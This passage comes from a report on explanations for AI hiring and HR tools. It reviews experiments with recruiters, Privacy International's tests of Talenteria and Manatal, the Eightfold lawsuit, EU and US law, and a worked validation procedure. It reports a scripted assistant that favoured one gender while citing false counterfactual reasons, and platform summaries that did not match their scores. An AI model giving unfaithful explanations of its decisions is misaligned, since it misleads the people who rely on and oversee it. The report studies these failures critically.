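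This experiment compared advice from a colleague with advice from a fictitious program called AI-Hire, and included no explanations. Since HR employees and students had behaved so similarly, Cecil and colleagues used only students to test explanations. In two experiments, AI-Hire coloured the words in the CV that were supposedly important to its advice, with darker colours for more important words. In a third, it showed a bar for each criterion, green if the applicant fully met the criterion and red if not.

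| Explanation | Correct without advice | Correct with advice only | Correct with advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured words, 60 seconds per CV | 70.6% | 73.7% | 74.4% |
| Coloured words, no time limit | 72.7% | 72.8% | 73.6% |
| Bars for each criterion | 72.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% |

None of the differences between the last two columns is significant. When the advice was wrong, explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 26 per cent in the first experiment, lowered them by 25 per cent in the second and raised them by 7 per cent in the third, but all three changes could be due to chance. Removing the time limit did not help, so haste alone does not explain the failure.

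The result for the bars is the most surprising, because Cecil and colleagues chose them to make mistakes easy to see. If every bar was green and AI-Hire still called the applicant unsuitable, there was a mistake somewhere. In the maze experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance when people could check them at a glance, by noticing that a line crossed a wall. Checking a bar takes longer, because a recruiter has to find the matching passage in a two-page CV.

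The bars did affect confidence when the advice was wrong. Participants who saw them were more confident in their own decisions than those who saw only the advice, by 0.34 points on a seven-point scale. When the advice was right, the bars made almost no difference to confidence. Wrong advice without an explanation left people less confident than no advice at all. The bars removed this doubt, which could prompt a recruiter to look at the CV again, but did not make decisions more accurate.

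### Real explanations against random ones

The researchers invented the explanations in both of these studies. In *Creating Healthy Friction*, Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2024) instead compared a working model's explanations with random ones. The participants were ten recruiters, ten company representatives who hire staff and ten job seekers, some of whom they found through the recruitment agency Randstad. Each person chose the best match from a list of five applicants or vacancies.

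The model was trained on records from Zhaopin, a large Chinese recruitment platform, and represented them as a network of people, jobs, skills and industries. Its explanations used attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that determine how much each connection counts. Participants could see these weights as a diagram of the connections, a bar chart and text that ChatGPT wrote from them. For the random explanations, the researchers kept the same facts but shuffled the weights. Everyone did the task twice, once with the model's explanations and once with the random ones, in random order.

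| Average for all 30 people | Random explanations | Real explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the choice (0 to 3) | 1.33 | 1.03 |
| Time taken | 366 seconds | 330 seconds |
| Transparency (1 to 10) | 7.12 | 7.43 |
| Usefulness (1 to 10) | 6.65 | 7.02 |
| Trust (1 to 10) | 6.36 | 6.65 |

"Correctness" here means agreement with what happened on the platform, where a 3 means the pair actually matched. None of the differences within any of the three groups is significant. Participants rated the random explanations nearly as highly as the real ones, and chose slightly better matches with the random ones.

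The interviews suggest this is because participants used the explanation as a summary of the applicant's record, weighed the facts themselves, and assumed that the model had done the same. The applicant whom recruiters and company representatives chose most often had done similar work before. The real explanation ranked that experience as the most important factor, while the random one gave it less weight than average. Participants who saw the random version still described the experience as the model's main argument.

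This is direct evidence that hiring professionals can overlook an unfaithful explanation, but the difference they had to notice could be small. Both versions listed the same facts, and the only change in the text could be "very important" instead of "somewhat important". An explanation that cited a degree the model had ignored, or left out a career gap it had penalised, might have been easier to catch.

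The design also made any benefit hard to detect. Participants saw the same five options in both rounds, and only seven of the 30 changed their choice. Schellingerhout and colleagues compared the rounds with a test meant for separate groups, although the same people took part in both, so they lost some of the precision of a repeated design. With ten people in each group, the study could have missed a considerable improvement.

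Some participants also misread the real explanations by assuming that every reason was an argument in favour of the match. Attention weights are never negative, so a large weight can belong to a factor that counted against the match. Participants were puzzled when a factor they considered irrelevant had a high weight.

### An assistant that always prefers one gender

An explanation could also affect whether people notice a model's bias and whether they copy it. *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) studied this with 363 people from the online platform Prolific, who played hiring managers. The researchers analysed 294 of them after removing careless or contradictory responses.

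Participants made 60 choices, each between two candidates. Each profile showed scores for experience, references, soft skills and education next to a computer-generated photograph, which was the only sign of the candidate's gender. Participants made the first 20 choices alone, the next 20 with an AI assistant, and the last 20 alone again. In each block of 20, 14 pairs consisted of a man and a woman.

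The assistant recommended the man in every mixed-gender pair for half the participants, and the woman for the other half. These recommendations did not come from a trained model. Within each half, some participants saw only the recommendation, while the rest also saw a counterfactual such as "If candidate B's Education had been higher, I would have recommended candidate B."

In the mixed pairs that sentence was false. The assistant decided by gender alone, so it would have made the same recommendation even if candidate B had the highest possible education score. A true counterfactual is that the assistant would have recommended candidate B if she had been a man. The software had picked a feature on which the losing candidate scored lower and presented it as the reason. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to plausible but unfaithful explanations.

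While the assistant was present, participants choosing between two candidates with comparable qualifications picked the one it recommended about 70 per cent of the time. The explanations did not significantly change this figure or how much participants said they trusted the assistant.

At the end, Kuhl and Bush asked whether participants had noticed anything about the assistant. Only eight of the 294 mentioned a systematic bias. The question was optional and did not mention gender, so others may have had suspicions they didn't write down. But 51 people tried to work out how the assistant decided, and guessed, among other things, that it favoured education, soft skills or the candidate on the left.

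To find out whether the bias lasted, the researchers compared the choices participants made alone before and after using the assistant. They counted only pairs with equal total scores, because gender is then the clearest remaining difference. This left 130 participants who had seen such pairs both before and after. Those who had seen no explanations shifted towards the gender the assistant preferred, while those who had seen counterfactuals shifted away from it.

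Kuhl and Bush describe this as a reversal and suggest that the counterfactuals provoked resistance, perhaps because people sensed the bias without being able to name it. But the significant result, an interaction (*p* = .003), shows only that the effect of the assistant's bias differed between people who saw explanations and people who didn't. It does not establish that either group's shift differed from zero, so the shift could be real in one group and noise in the other.

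The sample was also small, with 31 to 37 people in each of the four conditions. More than half of the participants had no equal-scoring pair in at least one of the two blocks, so many of the others probably had only a few. One or two choices could therefore have changed a person's result considerably. Resistance would also be a more convincing account if participants given explanations had followed the assistant significantly less while using it, but they did not.

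Even if the reversal is real, an employer shouldn't want it, because favoring women over men is also discrimination. The more useful finding for HR is that few people noticed when an assistant chose the same gender in all 14 mixed pairs. Each explanation covered one candidate and gave a respectable reason, so only someone who counted the choices across pairs could see the pattern.

Software could do the counting and display the result. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations designed to reveal racial bias in an AI's parole recommendations. The explanations reduced bias in participants' decisions but had no significant effect on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice uncritically. Parole differs from hiring, but a hiring tool could show a recruiter the equivalent information on one line, such as the share of men and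 the share of women it has recommended this month.

### What recruiters, managers and candidates ask for

The people who use job-matching software want different things from an explanation. In *A Co-design Study for Multi-stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations*, Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2023) interviewed two candidates, two recruiters and two company representatives about explanations presented as a text, a diagram of connections and a bar chart of feature attributions. Six people are too few to establish what each group prefers, but the reasons they gave reflect their jobs.

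| | Preferred form | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Short text with travel distance, salary and minimum requirements at the top | Deciding quickly whether a vacancy is worth a closer look |
| Recruiters | Text, with a longer version available | Finding arguments to persuade both the candidate and the company |
| Company representatives | Simplified diagram of connections | Seeing at a glance why the model made a match |

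The larger 2024 study broadly confirmed this. Recruiters and candidates relied on the text, and some ignored the charts. Company representatives were more divided than in the interviews, although most could imagine using the diagram once they were familiar with it.

None of the groups in the interviews liked the bar chart, which is the form closest to a SHAP display on an HR dashboard. Much of the problem was that this particular chart gave weights to other vacancies and candidates that the reader knew nothing about. The candidates said that a chart of their own skills would be helpful because it would show which skills had mattered for the match. The company representatives thought the chart could be used to check that the model had not used information irrelevant to the job. An attribution chart suits that purpose fairly well if it is faithful and includes every feature, but a chart of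 only the top three reasons does not.

The recruiters' wish for talking points is risky because a plausible text can help persuade a client even if it is unfaithful. Both recruiters said they would want to check the CV and the vacancy themselves, which would reveal invented facts but would not show whether the model had used the reasons given.

Participants in the 2024 study also asked for explanations that refer directly to the documents, such as that the vacancy requires two years of experience and the candidate has them. Schellingerhout and colleagues recommend listing the strengths and weaknesses of each match instead of arguing for it. This would suit how participants already used the explanations, and might prevent them from mistaking a reason against a candidate for one in her favour.

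However, people's preferences are a poor guide to what they understand. One company representative in the interviews said that if the model performed well enough, a reasonable-looking diagram would be sufficient reason to trust it completely. But explanations with shuffled weights also looked reasonable in the 2024 study.

### Outcomes that employers care about

The experiments differ in who took part and in what they could have revealed.

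| Study | People who saw explanations | Source of the explanations | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalff and Simbeck | HR managers | Mock-up | Correct answers about the screen |
| Cecil and colleagues | Students, some with HR experience | Fictitious program | Correct judgments of CVs |
| Schellingerhout and colleagues (2024) | Recruiters, company representatives, candidates | Working model | Agreement with a platform's records |
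| Kuhl and Bush | Online participants | Fixed rule with false reasons | Choices between men and women |

The evidence on whether explanations help HR professionals comes only from 410 managers who answered questions about a picture of a dashboard, and 20 recruiters and company representatives who chose from a short list. The managers liked the explanations but learned relatively little from them. The smaller group could hardly tell real explanations from random ones. Neither result rules out that explanations can help HR staff, but a vendor who claims that they do would need other evidence.

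None of these studies measured the quality of the people hired. Cecil and colleagues came closest to having a correct answer for the task by writing CVs that either met the criteria or did not, but applicants who meet the criteria still differ in how well they do the job.

The studies also did not test whether explanations help HR staff find a fault in the model itself, such as a reliance on the layout of the CV. To find such a fault, a recruiter would have to compare the explanations for many candidates, but all four studies presented explanations one case at a time. It is unknown whether explanations lead HR teams to draw up fairer shortlists, since Kuhl and Bush measured how people who don't hire for a living chose between two fictional candidates.

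All four studies concern recruitment, so they offer no direct evidence about resignation scores. These scores may be even harder to learn from, because a manager who cuts an employee's overtime after a high score and sees her stay can't tell whether she ever intended to leave.

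## Deployed hiring tools, court rulings and statutes

Most of the explanations researchers showed to HR staff were mock-ups. Outsiders can also test tools that employers buy, but they usually see only what a customer sees and have no access to the model.

### One CV, ten scores

Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (2026) reports such a test. In January and February 2026, the campaign group signed up as an employer for free trials of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. Two staff members acted as applicants, one for a legal post and one for a technical post. Each wrote a plain CV and had ChatGPT produce a second one. The group posted each job ten times with the same description and sent the same CV to all ten postings.

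| Platform, post and CV | Scores for identical applications |
|---|---|
| Talenteria, legal officer, plain CV | 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 |
| Talenteria, technologist, plain CV | 1.9 to 3.3 out of 10 |
| Talenteria, technologist, ChatGPT CV | 4.57, apart from one 4.4 |
| Manatal, technologist, plain CV | 28% in eight of ten cases |
| Manatal, technologist, ChatGPT CV | As low as 55% and as high as 78% |

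Talenteria's scores also varied when the same CV was submitted ten times to a single listing, so small differences between the listings cannot be the only cause of the variation.

The researchers then set Talenteria's software to reject anyone who scored below 6. Two of the ten legal applications scored below 6, but the software left both uncategorised, along with one that had scored 7. All the technologist applications scored below 6, but the software rejected only two. Both had scored 2.83, as had other applications that it did not reject. Privacy International suspects a technical fault. Even a perfect explanation of the scores would not have explained why the software rejected some applicants and not others.

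Talenteria also offers video interviews with a synthetic interviewer. Over 16 sessions the applicants gave scripted answers, and the legal officer's scores ranged from 4.9 to 6.0. This is weaker evidence of inconsistency than the CV scores, because the sessions differed. According to Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), the interviewer sometimes repeated a question and generated new follow-up questions each time, which the applicants always answered with the same evasive sentence.

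Both platforms scored the ChatGPT CVs higher, even though these had unfilled placeholders where the degree should have been. But ChatGPT had written them from the job advertisement, so the test can't distinguish a preference for machine-written text from one for the advertisement's wording. In its reply to the group, Talenteria (2026) denied any intentional preference and said that a CV tailored to the advertisement may look like a better match because it shares more of its terms.

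### The reasons beside the scores

Both platforms gave a written reason with each score. Talenteria in one case gave the legal applicant 7 out of 10, with a summary stating that the applicant had less than three years of relevant experience, short of the seven needed for a higher score. Manatal in one case gave the technologist 23 per cent, with a summary stating that the technologist met two required criteria but lacked experience in areas such as project management. Neither platform explained how it turned such findings into a number, and the wording of the summaries varied between identical applications.

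These reasons were at best incomplete. A lack of experience can't explain why one legal application scored 5.5 and another 7.23, since both listed the same experience. An applicant who got 5.5 and missed the cut-off could truthfully have been told that the same CV might have passed on another attempt.

The investigation does not establish whether the reasons were faithful. A tester could check the claim in Talenteria's summary by changing the CV to show seven years of experience and scoring both versions many times, but Privacy International reports no such test. It did change the job requirements on Manatal, adding proficiency in Chinese, English, Arabic, Russian, French or Spanish. The legal applicant's score rose from 60 to 70 per cent, although the CV listed no language qualifications. The group found the increase unexplained, but the software could have inferred that someone with an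 English CV speaks English. Adding only Arabic to the requirements would have avoided this ambiguity.

In one case the written reason did expose a bad rule. Talenteria lets employers set questions that disqualify applicants who answer them badly. The test applicants were asked which coding languages they knew, and they named several, including three of the five on the employer's list. The software gave them one star out of four because they had left out Java and C# and had named languages not on the list. A recruiter who read this reason could see at once that the software penalised extra knowledge. Talenteria replied that these questions are meant for strict requirements, such as a licence or permission to work in a country.

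Talenteria also pointed out that the trial used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation. The company has since moved to GPT-5 models, draws its scoring criteria more closely from each job description, and lets recruiters replace the software's score with their own. It accepts that scores may vary somewhat. The figures in the table may not describe the current products. An employer's own test results could go out of date just as fast, because Talenteria releases a new version about once a month. Manatal did not respond.

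### What a tester can learn without the model

Two different scores for the same CV are enough to prove that a tool is inconsistent, but ten applications are far too few to establish how often the inconsistency changes the outcome. If two of the ten fall below the cut-off, the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent.

A tester can also run counterfactual tests on the CV, repeating them enough times to separate an effect from the noise. But she can't tell whether the noise comes from a language model's random choice of words or from a fault elsewhere in the software. She also can't tell how the tool behaves with paying customers' settings.

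All of this requires an employer's account. An applicant normally sends one CV and sees neither the score nor the summary. Privacy International found no information on either platform's website about how a candidate could challenge a score.

### The Eightfold lawsuit

Two rejected applicants sued Eightfold, which sells hiring software to large employers, in California on 20 January 2026 over undisclosed scores. Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) alleges that Eightfold scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success" and draws on data they never submitted, such as social media profiles and location. It also alleges that employers often discard low-ranked applicants before anyone reads their applications, and that applicants have no chance to see or correct the reports.

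Eightfold disputes this. Jacobs, in *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*, quotes a spokesperson as saying the company uses only information from candidates and its customers and does not scrape social media. In April, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency, the kind of business the Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates. Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late* reports that the two sides completed their written arguments on 9 July 2026 and that the court had not ruled on the motion or made any findings.

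The applicants' claim is about secrecy, not bias. If they win, the judgment will not show whether Eightfold's scores predict success or which facts drive them. The court could, however, decide whether a hiring score counts as a consumer report. If scores do count, an employer would have to give the applicant a copy and a chance to respond before making a final decision. Jacobs notes that a federal agency issued guidance in 2024 that such scores are likely to be consumer reports, but later withdrew it.

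This 1970 law lets people find and correct wrong information, but it does not require anyone to explain a score. An applicant who saw a wrong job title in her report could have it corrected without learning whether it had affected her score.

### What European law requires of an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) goes further by entitling people to meaningful information about the logic behind a fully automated decision. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment had found her credit too poor. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every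 step would be enough.

The Court added that it could be sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court did not endorse any particular technique. Telling an applicant about one change that would have got her an interview may not show her how far the result depended on her data. A chart of SHAP values fits the Court's remark less well, because readers often can't use it to work out what the score would have been with different data.

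The words "actually applied" imply that an explanation must be faithful to the scoring. A readable paragraph that a language model wrote without any connection to the scoring would not meet that standard. If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

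This right covers decisions that software makes alone, and vendors usually say that recruiters make the final decision. Privacy International quotes the UK data protection regulator's view that whether a system counts as deciding alone depends partly on the degree and quality of human review. If Talenteria's software moves everyone who scores below 6 to a reject folder and nobody opens the folder, the software has in practice made the decision. In a 2023 case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a score that another company relies on heavily.

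Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that people make with the help of software. It applies when an employer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, such as a recruitment tool, and the decision significantly affects someone who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the employer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the ruling in C-203/22, Article 86 does not mention the principles actually applied. An employer could perhaps comply by explaining that the software ranked the applicants, that a recruiter read the top 20 applications and that this applicant came 35th, without explaining why she was ranked there.

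It is uncertain when applicants can begin to rely on Article 86. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. An applicant rejected before December 2027 could more safely rely on the GDPR, if it covers her case.

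### State rules in the United States

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making resemble the European approach. From 1 January 2027, they cover businesses that use software to replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in decisions such as hiring. If a person asks, the business must explain in plain language how the software processed their information to produce its output about them. Colorado and Connecticut also passed acts on automated decisions in 2026.

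| Rule | Must the explanation match what the software did? | Must the applicant be able to understand it? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as interpreted in C-203/22 | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Not expressly | Yes |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act, if the score is a consumer report | No explanation required, only disclosure and correction | No explanation required |
| California's privacy regulations | Yes, by implication | Yes |

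None of these rules sets a test for either quality, so an employer can decide that its explanations are "clear" without measuring whether applicants draw correct conclusions from them.

### Errors somewhere nearby

The GDPR also gives people the right to contest a fully automated decision. Huang and Grote say that a decision is contestable if the person has enough information to demand its reversal. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the usual explanations don't give people enough information to do this.

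Their argument starts from the decision-maker's own standard. Suppose an employer wants to interview everyone whose chance of doing the job well is above a threshold *τ*. Let *p(x)* be the true share of people with record *x* who would do well. The model's estimate of that share is *p̂(x̃)*, where *x̃* is the record on file, which may contain mistakes. Then

$$d(x)=1\ \text{ if }\ p(x)>\tau,\qquad \hat d(\tilde x)=1\ \text{ if }\ \hat p(\tilde x)>\tau$$

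where 1 means an interview and anything else is a rejection. The applicant's true record warrants *d(x)*, but she received *d̂(x̃)*. If the two differ, the employer has broken its own standard and should reverse the decision. A rejection can also be wrong when they agree, because she may be one of the people with a weak record who would have done well.

An applicant could try to show that the two differ by comparing an explanation with her own idea of how a sensible model behaves. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three such comparisons.

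| Explanation | What the applicant expects | What a conflict proves, if she is right |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Very similar people get the same decision | One of the two decisions is wrong |
| LIME | More experience never lowers the estimate | The estimate is wrong for some similar record |
| Anchor | Certain qualifications are enough for an interview | The model decides wrongly about some similar record |

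Suppose the model rejects an applicant with 35 months of experience but would have accepted her with 36. If both records deserve the same decision, the model is wrong about one of them. But perhaps neither deserves an interview, in which case the model was right to reject her and would have been wrong to accept her with 36 months.

LIME proves even less. If it gives experience a negative weight and its formula fits the model closely enough, the model's estimate must be wrong for some similar record. But every estimate could still fall on the correct side of the threshold. For example, the model might estimate 40 per cent when the true figure is 45 and the threshold is 60.

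Suppose the anchor is "applicants without a certificate are rejected", with exceptions in 5 per cent of similar cases. The applicant may believe that ten years of experience should be enough for an interview. If she is right, and more than 5 per cent of similar cases combine ten years of experience with no certificate, the exceptions can't cover them all, so the model wrongly rejects at least one. If she has ten years of experience herself and can prove that this must be enough, her own rejection was wrong too. But that argument rests on the rule about experience, so she could have made it without the anchor.

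The applicant's expectations may also be mistaken. An employer may have good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old if the job legally requires an adult. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that a conflict with the applicant's expectations can be a starting point for a challenge, but they object to treating it as proof because nearly every model is wrong somewhere.

### Evidence that can reverse a decision

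They propose three other kinds of evidence. The first is predictive multiplicity, the existence of equally accurate models that decide differently about the same person. Suppose an employer's training procedure could have produced 100 equally good models, of which 30 would have interviewed the applicant and 70 would have rejected her. If she deserves an interview, 70 models are wrong, and if she doesn't, 30 are. So a model picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about her. In general, if a share *q* of the models would interview her,

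$$P(\text{wrong decision})\ge\min(q,\,1-q)$$

The calculation assumes that her record is correct and that the employer has no good reason to prefer one model over the others.

This is good evidence that the procedure is unreliable for her, and a strong argument for having a person look at her application again. But it is weaker grounds for reversing the rejection than Freiesleben and colleagues suggest, because the bound can never exceed 50 per cent and so can't show that a rejection was more likely wrong than right.

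The same reasoning applies to a tool that gives different scores to the same CV. Two of Privacy International's ten legal applications scored below 6 and eight did not. If 6 was the right cut-off for an interview, the tool made at least two mistakes, whether or not the applicant deserved an interview.

The second kind of evidence is a mistake in the applicant's record. If the applicant can prove the true value, and the model decides differently when given it, the employer can't defend the rejection without questioning its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to see the data about them and to have "what-if access", which lets them run the model on a limited number of inputs of their choice.

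The third is evidence that the model never considered, such as a work sample from an applicant whom the software judged only on her CV. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, on average, the best possible predictions lead to no more wrong decisions when they use more information than when they use less. In practice, an employer has no model that can weigh an arbitrary work sample, so the applicant has to argue her case. The proof also doesn't account for the fact that she will send only evidence that helps her.

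All three kinds of evidence would burden the employer, which would have to train extra models, risk exposing trade secrets through what-if access, and read what applicants send in. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that an employer who can't support challenges should perhaps not automate the decision. They also say the GDPR arguably already gives people some right to this evidence, since it lets them express their point of view and requires organisations to correct inaccurate data. The Court of Justice did not decide in C-203/22 whether people are entitled to what-if access or to figures on predictive multiplicity.

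They leave aside discrimination, which is a separate ground for a challenge. A model can estimate *p(x)* perfectly and still treat people unfairly if the data reflect past discrimination.

### An applicant with five missing years

Wachter and colleagues thought counterfactuals could help people contest decisions by showing which facts were decisive. Huang and Grote add that counterfactuals take little effort to produce, reveal little about the model and are easy for laypeople to follow. But Huang and Grote consider them an inefficient way to find errors in data, and suggest letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own.

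The certificate formula from the discussion of counterfactual searches can show who is right. It gives 4 points for each year of experience, 10 for a certificate and half a point for each test mark, and the cut-off is 70. An applicant with eight years of experience, no certificate and a test mark of 80 should score 72 and get an interview. But the software misreads her CV and records three years of experience, so she scores 52 and is rejected.

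Several explanations of that rejection are true of the model, but they differ in how much they help her.

| What the employer tells her | Does it reveal the mistake? |
|---|---|
| "You would have got an interview with 7.5 years of experience" | Yes, because she has eight |
| "You would have got an interview with 4.5 more years of experience" | Probably not, because she may think she needs 12.5 |
| "You would have got an interview with a certificate and a test mark of 96" | No |
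| "Each year of experience raises the score" (LIME) | No |
| "Everyone with less than five years of experience and no certificate is rejected" (anchor) | Yes, because she has eight |
| "We recorded three years of experience" | Yes |

The first two rows describe the same counterfactual in different words. She might get the third if the vendor restricts the search to changes applicants can make within a few months. That limit is sensible for advice, but here it hides the error.

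Freiesleben and colleagues are right that the applicant can't count on a counterfactual to find the mistake, but their analysis understates what explanations can do. It combines explanations with beliefs about how a good model should behave, whereas the first counterfactual and the anchor help her because she knows her own work history. The employer's recruiters don't know that history, so they might learn nothing from the same sentence.

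Seeing her record is the most reliable way to find the mistake, but it doesn't show that the mistake mattered. If she really had five years of experience, the corrected score would be 60, still below the cut-off. To prove that the decision should change, someone has to enter the true figure and run the model again. That is a counterfactual test, and what-if access would let her do it herself. So the proposal to go beyond counterfactual explanations still relies on a counterfactual, which the applicant chooses because she knows it is true.

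Reporting predictive multiplicity would mislead an applicant whose data contained an error. If the employer trained 100 models and gave each the same wrong figure about her, all 100 might reject her. She would learn that the models agreed and might conclude that the decision was sound.

With a tool as variable as Talenteria's, one higher score after the correction could be due to chance. The employer would have to score both versions of the CV many times, or have a recruiter read the corrected CV and decide without the score.

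## How to validate explanations for HR decisions

Since the law sets no test for a clear explanation, an employer has to set its own. The nine steps below start with checks that an analyst can mostly run alone, then move to experiments with HR staff. If an explanation fails a step, someone should fix the fault before it goes to the next one. The pass marks are suggestions, and the employer should settle them before anyone sees a result.

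| Step | Question | Passes if | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | What does the explanation tell whom, and for which decision? | A tester could prove the claim wrong | Rewrite the claim or drop the explanation |
| 2. Prediction | Does the score predict something that matters for the job? | It beats a simple rule on later outcomes | Stop using the score |
| 3. Known answers | Do the reasons depend on what the model learned, and do they include a planted rule? | They change when the labels are shuffled, and the planted features come first | Choose another method |
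| 4. Changed records | Do the reasons predict how the score moves? | They beat common-sense guesses by 5 points | Choose another method or show tested counterfactuals |
| 5. Repetition | Do the reasons depend on the baseline, the method or the training run? | The main reason is the same in nine runs out of ten | Merge related features or show fewer reasons |
| 6. Wording | Does the text match the numbers? | 300 texts contain no wrong direction | Use fixed sentences |
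| 7. Comprehension | Do HR users draw correct conclusions? | They answer more questions correctly than users who see only the score | Redesign and test again |
| 8. Decisions | Do users catch more of the model's errors? | They overrule more wrong scores and no more right ones | Withhold the explanation |
| 9. Monitoring | Do the results still hold after an update? | Repeated tests stay above the original pass marks | Withdraw the explanation until it passes again |

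Suppose a company with 2,000 employees buys software that gives each employee a resignation score from 0 to 100. HR advisers use the scores to decide whom to invite to a talk about pay, workload or career. The software shows the three largest SHAP values beside each score, such as "overtime +12". The company's figures in this section are invented.

### Writing down the claim

An adviser could read "overtime +12" in at least three ways, and each needs a different check.

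| Reading | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Averaged over all orders of adding the features, her overtime adds 12 points | Recalculate the SHAP value |
| Her score would fall if her record showed less overtime | Change the record and rerun the model |
| She would be more likely to stay if she worked less overtime | Cut overtime for some employees and compare them with others |

The vendor can promise only the first. The company decides that its advisers need at least the second, so the second becomes the claim. The company also records who the user is (an HR adviser with a few minutes per case) and what the decision is (whom to invite and what to discuss).

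*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) suggests that the right explanation may depend on how much time the user has and whether she needs the reason for one decision or the patterns across all of them. An adviser with two minutes needs one reliable reason, while an HR manager looking for discrimination may have days to study the patterns.

They also point out that some systems need no explanation, because their mistakes have no serious consequences or because long use has shown that they work. They consider explanations useful when the formal problem leaves out part of what people want. That is true here, because the model predicts who will leave, while the company wants to know whom it could persuade to stay.

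### Checking the prediction first

Personnel psychologists were validating selection tests long before employers used machine learning. They consider a score valid if there is evidence that it supports the decision the employer makes with it. They can compare scores with later performance, or show that the test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist. The American Psychological Association approved the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018), from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), as authoritative guidelines for employee selection testing.

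The company scores everyone on 1 January and counts resignations until December. It hides the scores from managers, because a manager who talks someone out of leaving makes a correct prediction look wrong. Over the year, 160 of the 2,000 employees resign (8 per cent), including 60 of the 200 with the highest scores (30 per cent). A simple rule that picks 200 people with short service and no recent pay rise finds only 36 leavers (18 per cent), so the score passes.

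In hiring, the evidence covers only the people the employer hired, so the employer also needs a job analysis (a study of what the work requires) to show that the score measures something relevant.

Since 1978, the US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures have set out how employers can show that a procedure that screens out more of one group is still job-related. According to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sent a rule rescinding the interpretive parts of its version for final review on 16 October 2026, and its agenda listed January 2027 as the effective date. Employers could still face claims over unequal effects after the rescission, because that liability comes from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. In a June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department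 took a much narrower view of that liability, but the opinion is not a court decision.

The federal government's personnel office, OPM (2026), also removed the guidelines from its hiring regulations, but it still requires employment practices to be job-related and based on sound job analysis. Employers therefore have good reason to validate their scores whatever happens to the guidelines.

If the score fails, the employer should stop using it. A convincing explanation would only make people more willing to act on a useless number. At this stage, the employer should also compare average scores and error rates between men and women, and between other groups, because attributions can miss these gaps.

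### Four tests without users

For the first part of the known-answers step, an analyst shuffles the "resigned" column among the staff records, retrains the model and recomputes the explanations. With the real data, overtime is the main reason given for 31 per cent of employees. In 20 models trained on shuffled data, the figure ranges from 2 to 12 per cent. The explanations therefore depend on what the model learned. A single shuffle would be weak evidence, because overtime could come first in one of these models by chance.

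For the second part, the analyst keeps the staff records but replaces the real resignations with artificial ones, using a rule that makes people far more likely to resign if they work more than 20 hours of overtime a month and have had no pay rise for two years. The analyst trains a new model on this data and changes some records to confirm that the model has learned the rule. The analyst then checks whether overtime and pay rises come first in the explanations for employees affected by the rule. The rule should combine features in this way because, in Katakam's benchmark, attribution methods made many more mistakes on such rules than on weighted sums.

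A vendor that cannot use a customer's staff records can generate artificial ones. Katakam's generators need no private data, and Katakam suggests that software could use them to choose an attribution method automatically. But this tests the method on a model that nobody will use, so the method still has to pass on the model that the company bought.

The analyst therefore takes 200 employees whose records the vendor did not use for training and changes one displayed feature for each, such as overtime from 20 hours a month to 10. The new value has to be realistic, and linked entries such as overtime pay have to change with it. The analyst uses the attribution to predict whether the score will rise or fall. If overtime has a positive attribution, the score should fall when overtime falls. A colleague who sees the records, but neither the scores nor the explanations, also guesses whether each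 score will rise or fall.

| | Correct direction | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions | 170 of 200 | 85% |
| Common-sense guesses | 160 of 200 | 80% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise 85 per cent accuracy, but anyone could reach 80 per cent by assuming that overtime makes people leave and pay rises make them stay. The explanation adds 5 of the remaining 20 points, or a quarter, which just meets the company's pass mark.

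The analyst also compares the size of each predicted change with the actual change. If the attributions predict an average drop of 9 points but scores drop by only 4, the display may show the direction of each feature's effect but should not show the numbers.

For the repetition step, it helps to know which settings to vary. Sarpong and Commey trace the differences between attribution methods to five choices.

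| Choice | Question it settles | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | SHAP |
| Reference | Compared with what? | Integrated Gradients and some versions of SHAP |
| Path | By what route does the calculation move from the reference to the case? | Integrated Gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered records count as similar? | LIME |
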